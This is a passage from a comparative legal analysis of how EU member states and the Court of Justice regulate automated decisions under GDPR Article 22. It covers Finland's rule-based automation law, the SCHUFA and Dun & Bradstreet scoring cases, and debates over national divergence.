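Section 6 of the Hungarian act also has a narrower scope than its place in the surveys suggests. It is not among the provisions that section 2 lists as supplementing the GDPR. It applies to processing outside the GDPR, mainly by the police, the armed forces and the security services, so it does not help someone who has been refused benefits. The Austrian and Belgian articles on automated decisions have the same limit. Hungary does impose a duty to explain, but it is weak evidence that the opening clause produced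 new rights to an explanation.

### Review on request in Ireland and the United Kingdom

Section 57 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 applies to decisions that another enactment authorises or requires. It does not authorise any decisions itself, so an Irish benefits office needs permission under another law. If the decision grants the person's request, section 57 requires no further safeguard. In all other cases, the controller must take adequate steps to protect the person's interests, including arrangements for them to make representations, request human intervention and request an appeal.

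The exemption for granted requests resembles the German rule for insurers but applies in every sector, so it also covers loans approved on bad terms. For refusals, the Irish list is close to Article 22(3) of the GDPR. It does not require an explanation or a special notice, and it sets no deadline. The GDPR gives controllers one month to answer requests under Article 22, and a court would probably apply that limit here, but the section does not make this explicit.

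Section 14 of the United Kingdom's Data Protection Act 2018, as first enacted, set out a more precise procedure for automated decisions that the law required or authorised. The controller had to notify the person in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that it had taken a solely automated decision. The person had one month from receiving the notice to ask the controller to reconsider the decision or take a new one that was not solely automated. The controller then had to consider the request and any relevant information the person had sent, comply with the request, and tell the person in writing what steps it had taken and what the outcome was.

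The controller had one month to respond and could extend the period by two more for complex or numerous requests. A claimant who used her whole month could therefore be without a benefit for about four months between the notice and the answer. Still, she had deadlines to hold the controller to, and she knew from the notice that there was a decision to contest. A 2025 reform replaced the section.

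The British procedure had two gaps. Claimants could ask for reconsideration or a new decision, but only the new decision expressly required a human. A well-informed claimant would have asked for the new decision, but the choice would have puzzled most people. Section 14 also required the written reply to describe the steps taken and the outcome, but not to give reasons, so "We reviewed your file and the decision stands" would have come close to satisfying it. Other laws often require public bodies to give reasons.

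Procedures like these work well for errors that the claimant can recognise. A claimant who has lost her job, for example, can tell an official so, and that may solve her problem even if nobody explains the software. The procedures work less well when the refusal is based on a score, because she has to challenge the result without knowing what produced it, and the official reviewing her case may not know either. French law entitles her to this information before she argues her case, but she has to ask for it.

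### Slovenia's human rights assessment

Slovenia's draft data protection act, as described in the 2019 literature, would have required controllers to assess a system's impact on human rights and fundamental freedoms before using it for automated decisions. Such an assessment can find problems that no individual complaint would reveal. For example, if a benefit system refused single mothers twice as often as other applicants, each mother would see only her own refusal.

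A human rights impact assessment would have added less than it might seem, because the GDPR already requires an impact assessment for most systems of this kind, covering risks to people's "rights and freedoms" generally. But many controllers treat the GDPR assessment as an exercise in data security, and a duty that explicitly named human rights would have made it harder for them to leave out discrimination.

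The draft never became law in that form. Slovenia was very late in adapting its law to the GDPR. Parliament adopted the new Personal Data Protection Act in December 2022, and it took effect on 26 January 2023. The act does not appear to contain the draft's safeguard for automated decisions, which leaves Slovenian controllers with the GDPR's ordinary impact assessment. Surveys that list a Slovenian human rights assessment as an existing national safeguard are describing a proposal. The idea returned at EU level in Article 27 of the 2024 AI Act, which requires public bodies to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems.

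### Finland: rules that people write

Finland legislated later than most member states, and did so because of a domestic constitutional problem. Its authorities were already automating decisions on a large scale. The tax administration issues at least 14.5 million automated decisions a year, about five million of them on ordinary personal income tax. The social insurance institution, Kela, issues about 200,000 on matters such as stopping or adjusting basic unemployment allowance, and 130,000 on student benefits. These figures come from Grundlagsutskottet's *Utlåtande GrUU 81/2022 rd*, the Finnish parliament's Constitutional Law Committee's opinion on the government's bill.

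The committee had warned since 2018 that general administrative law did not deal with automated decisions properly. Under the Finnish constitution, officials are personally answerable for what they do in office, and when a decision is automated, it may be hard to say which official is responsible. The committee also held that the GDPR was an insufficient basis because it protects personal data but does not guarantee good administration. It told the government to examine the need for general rules before proposing any more rules for individual sectors.

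Finland's general rules on automated decisions took effect on 1 May 2023. *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023) added them to the Administrative Procedure Act, and *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023) added duties for the authorities that run automated decision systems. Existing systems had 18 months to comply. Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, describes the two acts as the national legal basis that Article 22 of the GDPR requires.

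#### Which decisions qualify

In Finland, an authority may decide a case automatically if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. For instance, an official could judge whether a claimant had a valid reason for leaving her job, and software could then calculate the benefit and issue the decision. Cases that do not meet these conditions go to a human, according to *Automated decision-making* by the Finnish Legal Register Centre (Oikeusrekisterikeskus).

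The government's bill would have allowed automation when the authority had concluded in advance that a case needed no individual consideration. The committee pointed out that a decision's lawfulness would then have depended on the authority's own opinion, and it changed the test. Under the act as passed, the test is whether the case in fact contains matters that need individual consideration, which a court can check. The committee also rightly warned that even a very clear case may need individual consideration, because officials must always act proportionately. For example, a rule that stops a benefit when someone misses a deadline by a day usually needs no judgment to apply, but it does if the person missed the deadline because they were in hospital.

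#### Why a trained model does not qualify

The decision must also follow "processing rules", which the act on information management defines as rules that a natural person has written in advance to guide automatic processing. They must be based on the applicable law. Hirvonen (2023), a legal researcher at the University of Helsinki, described the bill's scope as "rule-based" automation. Traficom tells its customers that it does not use learning AI for automated decisions.

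The Finnish test is stricter than the French one. The French ruling excludes software that changes its own rules without approval, but leaves room for a model that the authority has trained, approved and fixed. The Finnish test also excludes this fixed model, because no person drew up its rules. Staff could read and adopt all the rules of a small decision tree, which sorts applications through a few yes-or-no questions, but some of those rules may still have no basis in law. For example, a tree trained on past refusals may contain a question about whether the applicant is under 25 and has moved twice in a year. These facts may predict refusals well, but if the benefit statute does not mention them, the authority has no legal ground for refusing anyone because of them.

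This is a strong argument for the Finnish rule where the law fixes the conditions for a benefit, because the authority's task is then to apply those conditions, and a prediction of what officials would have done is a poor substitute. However, the rule also excludes models that might detect errors or unusual cases better than hand-written rules do. Hand-written rules can also be wrong. If a programmer misreads the income limit, the software will repeat the mistake in every case it decides.

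The second act addresses that risk by placing duties on the authority. The committee had complained that the bill required documentation without defining its contents. Under the act as passed, the documentation must show how the authority prevents discrimination, investigates a case, hears the person, and gives reasons or why it may omit them. A named person approves the documentation after checking that it is lawful. The authority must then adopt a formal decision to deploy the system, publish that decision online and monitor the results. It must correct without delay any error it finds that could affect decisions, and record the error's effects. For at least five years, it must be able to show which rules were used to decide a particular case and where a human took part. Staff who carry out these duties are subject to the criminal law on misconduct in office, even if they are not formally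 civil servants.

#### What the person can do

The decision must tell our claimant that software made it and where she can find the deployment decision. Unlike an ordinary decision, it need not name an official she can contact, but the deployment decision must include contact details. The authority may automate her case only if she can ask it to review every part of the decision free of charge, and it may not automate the review. As in Ireland, the law relaxes this condition when the authority grants a request, provided the request concerns nobody else.

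None of these rules apply to automation that stops short of a final decision. The Finnish patent and registration office, PRH, uses software to prepare draft decisions for its officers and states that this is not automated decision-making under the act. Authorities also use software to select which cases a human should examine, sometimes by profiling people. The Constitutional Law Committee noted that the bill did not regulate this and asked parliament's Administration Committee to consider whether those stages needed general rules. A learning model that the act excludes from making decisions could therefore still be used to draft refusals for an official to sign, or to select whose claims to scrutinise, unless another law prevented it. France's duty to explain covers more of these uses because it applies whenever an algorithm contributed to an individual decision.

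### One refusal in five countries

The table shows how five legal systems treat the claimant with the outdated income figure. The software compared her income with a fixed limit, without profiling her or using sensitive data. In all five countries, the GDPR itself requires the authority to tell her in advance about solely automated decisions and the logic involved, so the table lists only what national law adds.

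In Germany, social benefits have their own procedural code, Book X of the Social Code. Section 31a of that code is more permissive than Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not cover these benefits. Section 31a allows a fully automated decision whenever there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it does not require a further law to permit automation. The duty to consider facts that the automated procedure would miss also applies to social benefits.

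The deadlines come mostly from general rules on challenging official decisions. They can differ for particular benefits.

| | Is it allowed? | Does national law require a notice? | What must the authority explain? | Who reviews the refusal? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes, under Article 47 | Yes, and the decision is void without it | On request, the algorithm's role, the data and their sources, the parameters and weights, and the operations | The authority, which may not rely on the algorithm alone | She normally has two months to ask; two months' silence counts as a refusal |
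| Germany | Yes, if there is no reason for an official to handle the case | No special notice | Reasons for the refusal, with some exceptions for automated decisions | The authority or a higher one, after an objection | She normally has one month to object; she can usually sue after three months without an answer |
| Ireland | Only if another enactment authorises or requires it | Not under section 57 | Nothing specific under section 57 | A human at the authority, if she asks; she can also request an appeal | Section 57 sets no deadline |
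| Netherlands | Yes, if necessary for a legal obligation or public task | Not under Article 40 | Reasons for the refusal | The authority, after an objection | She has six weeks to object; the authority then normally has six weeks, or twelve with an advisory committee |
| Finland | Yes, if people wrote the rules and the case needs no individual consideration | Yes, including where to find the deployment decision | Reasons for the refusal, plus published information about the system | An official at the authority, free of charge | She normally has 30 days to ask; the authority must treat the request as urgent |

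## How the Court of Justice narrowed national discretion

When the member states wrote these laws, each parliament could largely decide which safeguards were suitable. In a December 2023 ruling on a refused loan, the CJEU made the three protections in Article 22(3) a minimum for every authorising law. In February 2025, it also limited how far national law may let companies keep their scoring methods secret.

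### The refused loan behind the SCHUFA case

In July 2018 a woman called OQ in the court papers applied to TeamBank's EasyCredit service for a €5,000 loan. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%. The bank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and turned her down. SCHUFA held no negative payment records on her, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

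A SCHUFA score estimates how likely a person is to do something in future, such as repay a loan. SCHUFA assigns the person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group has. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her which data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She then sued the commissioner in the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score can itself be a solely automated decision.

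If SCHUFA had been right that only its customers make decisions, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have had to provide one, and the bank could not have done so because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

The CJEU considered the three conditions in Article 22(1). The GDPR does not define "decision", but under recital 71 a decision may include "a measure", and the court considered the term broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, which met the second condition. For the third, the court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A score with that much influence significantly affects the applicant, so calculating it is already a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The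 court added that a narrower reading would let companies circumvent Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

The third step depends on how lenders behave, which can vary between lenders. Eleven days after the judgment, Hoffmann (2023) pointed out in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“* that the court had not settled when a score stops being decisive or how anyone could prove it.

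It is also unclear how far the court's reasoning extends to an organisation that both calculates a score and acts on it. A benefits agency that scores its own claimants has all the information it needs to explain the result, so the gap that worried the court does not arise. But the court's definition of a decision does not require two organisations, and an official who stops benefits whenever the score is high relies on it much as a bank does when it refuses nearly everyone with a low score.

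The court held that Article 22 prohibits scoring that plays a determining role in credit decisions, unless one of the exceptions applies. Some reports made the ruling sound like a complete ban. Bloomberg Law's *EU Court Delivers Blow to Consumer Credit Rating Firm Schufa* (2023) reported that the GDPR prohibits businesses from giving SCHUFA's scores "a determining role" in credit decisions.

### What an authorising law must contain

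The most important part of the judgment for national legislatures is the passage on Article 22(2)(b). The court held that a law authorising automated decisions must require the controller to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, minimise errors and correct inaccuracies, keep the data secure and prevent discriminatory effects. The law must also give the person affected at least the three protections in Article 22(3).

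The court derived this minimum from the non-binding recital 71, not from the wording of Article 22, and in effect restored much of what the European Parliament had proposed in 2014. But it left the recital's "explanation of the decision reached" out of its list.

In its passage on safeguards, the CJEU told the Wiesbaden court what to look for in the German authorising law, which that court had to examine next. This weakens the objection a government might raise that the passage was not needed for the CJEU's formal answer, which covers only whether a score can be a decision.

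The court also held that an authorised decision must still comply with the GDPR's general principles, such as accuracy and data minimisation, and have a lawful ground under Article 6. States may add their own rules to that article only where the processing rests on a legal obligation or a public task, not where a company relies on consent, a contract or its legitimate interests. They also may not fix in advance the result of weighing a company's interests against a person's rights. A national law declaring that a lender's interest in scoring always prevails would therefore be invalid, even if it included safeguards.

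### What the court left open about section 31

Section 31 of the German data protection act was the only provision that might have authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it, because it regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. If calculating a score was a decision, Germany could regulate it, but section 31 did not clearly do so. Otherwise, the opening clause did not apply, and Germany probably had no power to impose its own conditions on scoring.

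The CJEU recorded these doubts but did not adopt them. It noted that if section 31 was incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and breaching the prohibition in Article 22(1). It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether section 31 was an authorising law at all and, if so, whether it met the conditions just described. The Wiesbaden court had also asked whether the GDPR ruled out a provision like section 31, but only if the answer to its first question was no. The CJEU answered yes to the first question, so it did not address the second.

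The CJEU did not strike down section 31 or express its own doubts about it. Yet in its November 2026 decision on the new scoring law, the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of German data protection regulators, cited the paragraph reporting the Wiesbaden court's doubts as authority for its view that national law may not regulate when processing particular data is lawful. The actual support, two paragraphs earlier in the judgment, is narrower. It covers consent, contract and legitimate interests, the grounds that matter most to private companies, and leaves states more room to regulate public bodies.

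### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the right to an explanation

In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract at €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as unable to pay. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court and lost in October 2019, but still gave CK no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that she already had enough information.

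The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her, oddly, suggested that her credit standing was very good. An expert appointed by the Administrative Court of Vienna thought that the agency should disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check what it had disclosed.

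In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU adopted a different standard for Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The court held that the controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and a system's complexity does not excuse the controller from explaining it. The agency also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the favourable picture it had given CK.

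The court suggested it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. An agency might tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. Such an explanation is much more useful to most people than a formula. It can also reveal more than the agency would like. The expert's list of relevant data included CK's date of birth, address and sex. An applicant who learned that a man with the same record would have passed would have good grounds for a discrimination complaint. But the explanation does not show whether the weight given to a factor was justified.

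The judgment largely settles the dispute that Wachter and colleagues began in 2017. The court held that Article 15, which is binding, gives people a right to an explanation of a particular decision, because they cannot effectively contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The right applies whichever exception the controller relies on, including a national authorising law, so it fills the gap left by the SCHUFA judgment.

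It also reduces the differences between the five countries in the benefits example. The GDPR itself now lets an Irish or Dutch claimant demand an explanation of a solely automated refusal, and she can get the outdated income figure through her ordinary right of access to her data. French law still goes further because it expressly covers weights and also applies when an official decides with an algorithm's help.

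### Why trade secrets cannot win automatically

Section 4(6) of the Austrian data protection act excluded access "as a rule" if it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) rules out applying such a provision. A controller that wants to keep information secret must show it to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

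The Austrian rule is open to objection because it fixed the outcome before anyone had examined the information claimed to be secret. A general exclusion treats a complete scoring formula, which may be very valuable to a competitor, the same as the fact that an applicant's address lowered her score, which probably is not. It also gives companies a reason to describe as much as possible as secret. The court relied on its SCHUFA judgment here because a national law had again fixed the result of a balancing exercise in advance.

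Member states can still restrict the right of access under Article 23 of the GDPR, but a restriction must be necessary and proportionate and must respect the essence of the right. Trade secrets can justify withholding some details, but not all information. In practice, someone denied details on grounds of secrecy may need to complain or sue before anyone checks whether the claim is valid.

### How national courts applied the judgments

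CK's case went back to the Vienna court, which had to decide what the agency must disclose to her. Other Austrian cases soon followed. PPC Land reports that the Federal Administrative Court ruled in August 2025 that another credit agency, KSV1870, must explain the scoring procedures it had actually applied. In September, an Austrian authority found automated credit scoring unlawful.

OQ won in Wiesbaden on 19 November 2025, more than seven years after TeamBank refused her loan. The bank had argued that the score was only one factor among many, alongside checks on income and debts. The court disagreed, partly because SCHUFA had built a special scoring model for this bank's loans, which suggested that the bank gave the score considerable weight.

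SCHUFA therefore had to tell her which data it had used, rank them by influence and explain how changes would have affected the score. It did not have to disclose its formula. The court also noted that in April 2025 SCHUFA had announced a new score with twelve published criteria in place of more than 250 possible factors. SCHUFA had little reason to keep its old method secret when it was about to publish the new one. The court ordered the Hessian commissioner to act but let the commissioner choose the measures. PPC Land's account mentions no finding on whether section 31 was valid.

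The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), Germany's highest civil court, considered Hoffmann's question about proof in October 2026. SCHUFA had given the claimant a table of scores but did not explain why the stated probabilities for enquiries by the same bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to explain more, without asking whether any score had harmed the claimant. The federal court overturned that order and sent four such cases back to Dresden, as n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports.

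SCHUFA won the appeal, but the reasoning mostly helps consumers. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, explains that a claimant must show that the agency sent a score to a company and that he suffered an adverse contractual decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless the agency rebuts this. Several higher regional courts had required more. OQ would have met the test easily, because her score and her refusal came in the same month. The presumption solves the problem of proof well, because an applicant cannot see how the bank made its decision.

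However, people have no right to this explanation until a company has used a score against them. A score that SCHUFA calculates only for the person's own information, and never sends to anyone else, falls outside Article 22. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts", 2026), the lawyer Beata Hubrig warned that the rulings set a dangerous course. Her concern is reasonable, because someone planning to apply for a mortgage would benefit most from an explanation before the bank refuses the application.

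### Can a state demand more?

Germany's replacement for section 31 tests how far a state can go beyond the minimum. The first attempt was a bill that the cabinet approved in February 2024. SCHUFA welcomed the bill in *Entwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes* (2024), an entry in the parliament's lobby register, and described the proposed section 37a as a secure legal framework. But the digital industry association Bitkom argued in *Änderungen am Entwurf eines ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatengesetzes* (2024) that the section clearly exceeded the power in Article 22(2)(b). In *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024), the rival credit agency CRIF considered parts of the section contrary to EU law.

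That bill did not become law, but section 37a did in 2026, and its final version closely follows the CJEU's list. People can contest a score-based decision, state their view and have a human decide. The Bundestag's legal affairs committee expected about 20,000 challenges a year and allowed 15 minutes for each, including the time to collect the data and write a reply. A reviewer could correct a mistaken identity in that time but could hardly reconsider someone's creditworthiness.

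Section 37a also goes beyond the GDPR by requiring agencies to say, on request, how reliable a particular score is as a prediction. The Federal Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives no such right, so the German legislature has added one. The committee suggested that agencies could state a Gini coefficient, which here measures how well a score separates people who pay from people who do not. Few applicants will find that number informative, but the committee also wanted agencies to compare the score with those of other parts of the population.

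The new right may be hard to enforce because section 37a uses two phrases that the federal court had found too vague in the Dresden order. One refers to the criteria that influence a score "most strongly", and the other to the score's "reliability" (*Aussagekraft*). Claimants will probably have to specify what they want in more detail than the statute does.

The bans on particular data are more vulnerable to challenge. Bitkom (2026) objected that an absolute ban on address and account data would endanger established fraud checks. The committee replied that separate fraud checks, such as automatic address matching in online shops, fall outside the section. A legal objection remains, because an absolute ban seems to prescribe the result of a balancing exercise, which the CJEU does not allow states to do.

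Germany can reasonably answer this objection by arguing that it did not have to authorise automated scoring at all, so it should be able to authorise only scores that leave out certain data. The CJEU also requires authorising laws to prevent discrimination, and excluding sex and address is an obvious way to reduce that risk. This defence works only if the bans on using such data are conditions of the national exception and not rules for all credit scoring.

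Companies can therefore still avoid the bans by relying on another exception. During the committee's deliberations, the AfD, an opposition party, argued that borrowers would consent to wider use of their data in the hope of better terms. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and a bank that made every loan conditional on consent would struggle to show that it was. But Germany cannot abolish the consent exception for ordinary data, so it cannot fully prevent companies from using consent to avoid the bans.

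States have much more freedom with public authorities, whose processing usually rests on a legal obligation or public task. Neither judgment undermines France's ban on algorithms that revise themselves without approval, or Finland's requirement that people write the rules. Both are conditions that a state attaches to its own permission, and they give people more protection than the minimum.

### Can a state offer less?

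The SCHUFA judgment makes the weaker national laws harder to defend. Germany's rule for insurers and section 57 of the Irish act both contain exceptions for requests that are granted, but the CJEU made no such exception. This matters most for someone who is granted a benefit at too low a rate, because section 57 would give them no right to a human review.

The Dutch exemption has a different weakness, because it leaves the safeguards for public bodies' automated decisions to the general objection procedure. The CJEU held that the law authorising the decision must itself contain the safeguards, which supports the Dutch data protection authority's criticism. The Netherlands could argue that its administrative statutes should be read together, since it makes no difference to a claimant which act provides a proper reconsideration. This argument seems fair where the objection procedure guarantees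 human review.

Sweden is in the most difficult position, because section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act contains none of the three protections, and the CJEU requires human intervention "on the part of the controller", not just an appeal to a court. Sweden could point to other sections of the act, which allow and sometimes oblige an authority to change its own decisions, but section 28 does not require a human to carry out that review.

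## Four readings of the national differences

National safeguards still differ above the minimum that the CJEU set in 2023, and scholars, campaigners and businesses disagree about what the differences mean. Some see them as experiments that can show which safeguards work. Others think they let companies look for the weakest rule or the most lenient regulator. A third view is that the differences confuse companies and the people they make decisions about. A fourth is that the wording of national laws hardly matters because almost nobody enforces Article 22.

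### Experimentation

The best-known statement of the idea that states can experiment comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). The majority struck down a 1925 Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice and allowed a state commission to refuse one where a town already had enough supply. Brandeis wrote that a state may "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". The Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann* attributes the dissent to his support for a larger regulatory role for government as well as his devotion to federalism.

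In that sentence Brandeis claimed only that a failed experiment would stay local, not that other states would learn from a successful one. But earlier in the dissent he explained why Oklahoma was in a good position to experiment. The state had regulated ice companies for 17 years before 1925. Its commission had asked for clearer powers as early as 1911 and later set aside a day each week for complaints about ice. In 1924 it reportedly received 375 formal complaints. The legislature therefore had a long record of what had gone wrong under the old rules.

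Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, described a more organised kind of experiment in the EU, which they call experimentalist governance. It works as a cycle:

1. The member states and the EU institutions agree on broad goals and on ways to measure progress.
2. National ministries and regulators pursue the goals as they see fit.
3. In return, they report their results regularly, and their peers compare these with the results of other approaches.
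4. The participants revise the goals, the measures and the procedures.

Sabel and Zeitlin treat these steps as functions that many kinds of institution can perform, so the lack of a formal peer review does not necessarily rule out this reading. They list data privacy among the fields that work this way, and their later book on the subject includes a chapter on data privacy by Abraham Newman, according to European Sources Online. But parliaments write the laws that authorise automated decisions, so the cycle would have to include them as well as the regulators who meet in the European Data Protection Board.

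Sabel and Zeitlin (2012), in *Experimentalist Governance*, use the example of EU water law, whose goal is "good water status". An authority can compare samples from a river with samples from elsewhere. Article 22 gives parliaments a goal, "suitable measures", but no agreed way to tell whether they have reached it. Countries could perhaps compare the share of automated refusals that turn out to be wrong, or the time it takes to correct one.

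They also argue that experimentalism suits fields where local conditions vary too much for uniform rules. This fairly describes public administration in Europe. Finland, for instance, wrote its automation rules partly to keep officials personally answerable, a constitutional concern that a single EU rule could easily have missed.

Malgieri's 2019 survey adds a legal argument for national variation. He considered several national safeguards innovative, including the French duty to explain, the British review procedure and Slovenia's proposed human rights assessment. A single rule would probably have limited protection to what governments could agree on in 2016, whereas the opening clause let some parliaments go further. The Slovenian proposal failed, but Finland's 2023 rules are at least as inventive as any he could have included in 2019.

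For these differences to work as experiments, the laws must really differ, someone must measure the results of each, and lawmakers must revise their rules in response. Suppose claimants in France, who can ask for the data behind a refusal, got mistakes corrected twice as often as claimants in Sweden. To draw a lesson from this, researchers would need both countries to count refusals, challenges and corrections in the same way, and would have to rule out other causes, such as a higher rate of obvious errors in the French records. The Swedish government would then have to act on the finding.

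If the experimentation reading is right, there should be national evaluations with figures, ministries that cite results from other countries, and amendments based on this evidence. Fossum, who has written critically about the theory, describes its core as "learning from the comparison of alternative approaches". A parliament can copy another's clause without comparing anything, so copied wording would not be enough to support this reading. The GDPR does little to prompt such comparison. For example, it requires member states to notify the Commission of their special rules on employees' data, but not of their laws authorising automated decisions.

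### Arbitrage

Brandeis also described the opposite danger. In a 1933 dissent about a Florida tax on chain stores, he recounted how American states had competed for company registrations by relaxing their corporate laws, in a race "not of diligence but of laxity".

The theory of a race to the bottom generalises his account. A company that can choose where to establish itself picks the state with the lightest rules. That state gains jobs, fees or tax revenue, and other states loosen their rules to compete. Voters may not stop the process, because many of the people harmed live elsewhere. The theory holds only if companies can move cheaply, the rules cost enough to be worth avoiding, and governments want the business.

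Public authorities cannot take part in such a race. The French family benefit funds cannot move to Sweden to take advantage of its shorter list of safeguards. A bad Swedish rule for benefits mostly harms people in Sweden, which fits Brandeis's condition that a state's experiments not endanger the rest of the country. But when a bank in Dublin lends online to people in Madrid, lenient Irish rules may harm Spanish applicants.

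The bank could exploit national differences by looking for a country whose law authorises automated decisions on easy terms, or one with a lenient regulator. Without moving, it could pay an employee to approve every refusal. A German bank could also rely on the contract exception to use data that section 37a excludes.

Most public criticism concerns the choice of regulator. The Vienna campaign group noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, has long argued that the one-stop shop lets large technology companies choose their supervisor when they choose a European headquarters. It accuses the Irish authority in particular of being slow and lenient. noyb is right about how the law works, but it is harder to prove that companies chose Ireland for its regulator, because Ireland also has low corporate taxes and an English-speaking workforce, and several of these companies arrived years before the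 GDPR.

noyb's complaint would stand even if all 27 member states had identical laws on automated decisions, since their regulators would still differ in staff, speed and attitude. Evidence for it would therefore not show that the opening clause in Article 22 had done any harm. To show that, one would need a company that chose a country because of its authorising law. The legal scholar Céline Castets-Renard comes closer to this version of the argument. Castets-Renard (2019), in *Accountability of Algorithms in the GDPR and Beyond*, warned that unequal protection could result in "different levels of competition between the member states", though she presented this as a risk and not as something that had already happened.

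Strict rules can also spread. The political scientist David Vogel, in *Trading Up* (1995), called this the California effect. California set stricter car emission standards than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them because the market was too large to lose. Once they had paid to develop cleaner cars, they had less reason to resist the same standards elsewhere and some reason to want their competitors to face them. Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) makes a related argument about EU rules that companies follow worldwide. In her account, this happens when a large market has strict rules and the capacity to enforce them, the regulated activity cannot easily move away, and companies find it impractical or too expensive to vary what they do by market.

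National safeguards inside the EU meet some of Bradford's conditions but not others. Borrowers rarely move abroad to get a loan, so a lender that wants French customers has to lend in France. But the lender can easily vary its practices by country. It probably needs a separate scoring model for each country anyway, because credit records differ, and it could send detailed explanations to French applicants and short ones to everyone else. Carmakers find it much harder to build a different engine for each state. A strict national safeguard should therefore spread less readily than an emission standard, except among companies that run one system for the whole of Europe.

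*Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) pointed out that the new "safe harbor" agreement on sending personal data from the EU to the United States left out the rule on automated decisions, and that legislators outside Europe had shown little willingness to adopt it. Some have since done so. Brazil's 2018 data protection law, for example, gives people a right to have automated decisions reviewed. But Brazil followed the EU's common approach, so its law offers little evidence about whether a safeguard found only in France or Finland would spread.

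If companies engage in arbitrage, those that make many automated decisions are likely to gather in countries with light rules or lenient regulators, and parliaments are likely to weaken their safeguards to attract or keep them. If Vogel and Bradford are closer to the truth, companies are likely to offer the strictest country's safeguards to customers everywhere, and national laws are likely to move towards the strictest standard. If neither happens, that would suggest that the differences are too small, or the laws too poorly enforced, for companies to care.

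### Confusion

Castets-Renard mainly objected that the differences defeat the purpose of having a regulation. She compared the French, German, Irish and British laws and found that each country had taken a different approach, with fewer common rules than she had expected. She considered the EU's unification "only partial and, consequently, insufficient", especially for companies that need to base their activities on a single rule.

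Castets-Renard judged the national differences against the Commission's Digital Single Market Strategy of May 2015, which promised people and businesses better access to online goods and services across Europe, and fair conditions for the companies that provide them. A company that has to study a different set of safeguards in each country may decide not to offer its service in some of them. She called the consequences "potentially catastrophic" because more and more economic activity depends on algorithms. So strong a phrase needs figures on cost or lost trade to support it.

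The business case for uniform rules rests on fixed costs. Suppose it costs €10,000 to have a lawyer check one country's rules on automated decisions. A lender that operates in all 27 member states would pay €270,000, which a large bank could easily afford but a start-up might not. On these assumptions, varied rules protect established companies from new competitors, even if none of the rules is strict.

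Supporters of a single rule disagree about how strict it should be. Castets-Renard admired the French approach and suggested extending its duty to explain to private companies. She also recognized that if other states followed France one by one, each in its own way, people would be better protected, though they and the companies would find the rules even harder to navigate. Many businesses, by contrast, want a single rule so that they have fewer duties. Evidence that national differences are burdensome would support both camps without showing which rule the EU should choose.

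Businesses also complain about vague rules, which is a separate problem from national differences. In June 2026, during the negotiations on the GDPR amendments, the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv objected in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* ("The Council backs away from simplifying GDPR rules") that the member states' emerging position would leave companies with more uncertainty and make them more dependent on non-binding guidance. That objection concerns the common EU text. A single rule can be as unclear as 27 different ones, and a company unsure what "solely" means would still be unsure in a country with a shorter statute.

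A private company may also face fewer national differences than the number of laws suggests. If it relies on contract or consent, the GDPR's three protections apply in every member state. Many of the most distinctive national rules, including those in Finland and most of those in France, cover public authorities, which do not operate across the EU. The German rule for insurers and the French disclosure duty for companies are among the exceptions. An ordinary lender may find it harder to work out which country's law applies than to comply with it.

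These differences can also confuse the people affected. If a Dublin bank refuses an applicant in Madrid, she may not know that Irish law could matter to her. Even specialists make mistakes. Castets-Renard described section 37 of the German act as an exception for the healthcare sector, although it applies to insurance contracts. She also wrote that people in Britain had 21 days to ask for a decision to be reconsidered, when the British act allowed a month. Such mistakes are easy to make when comparing four countries' new laws, and they support her argument.

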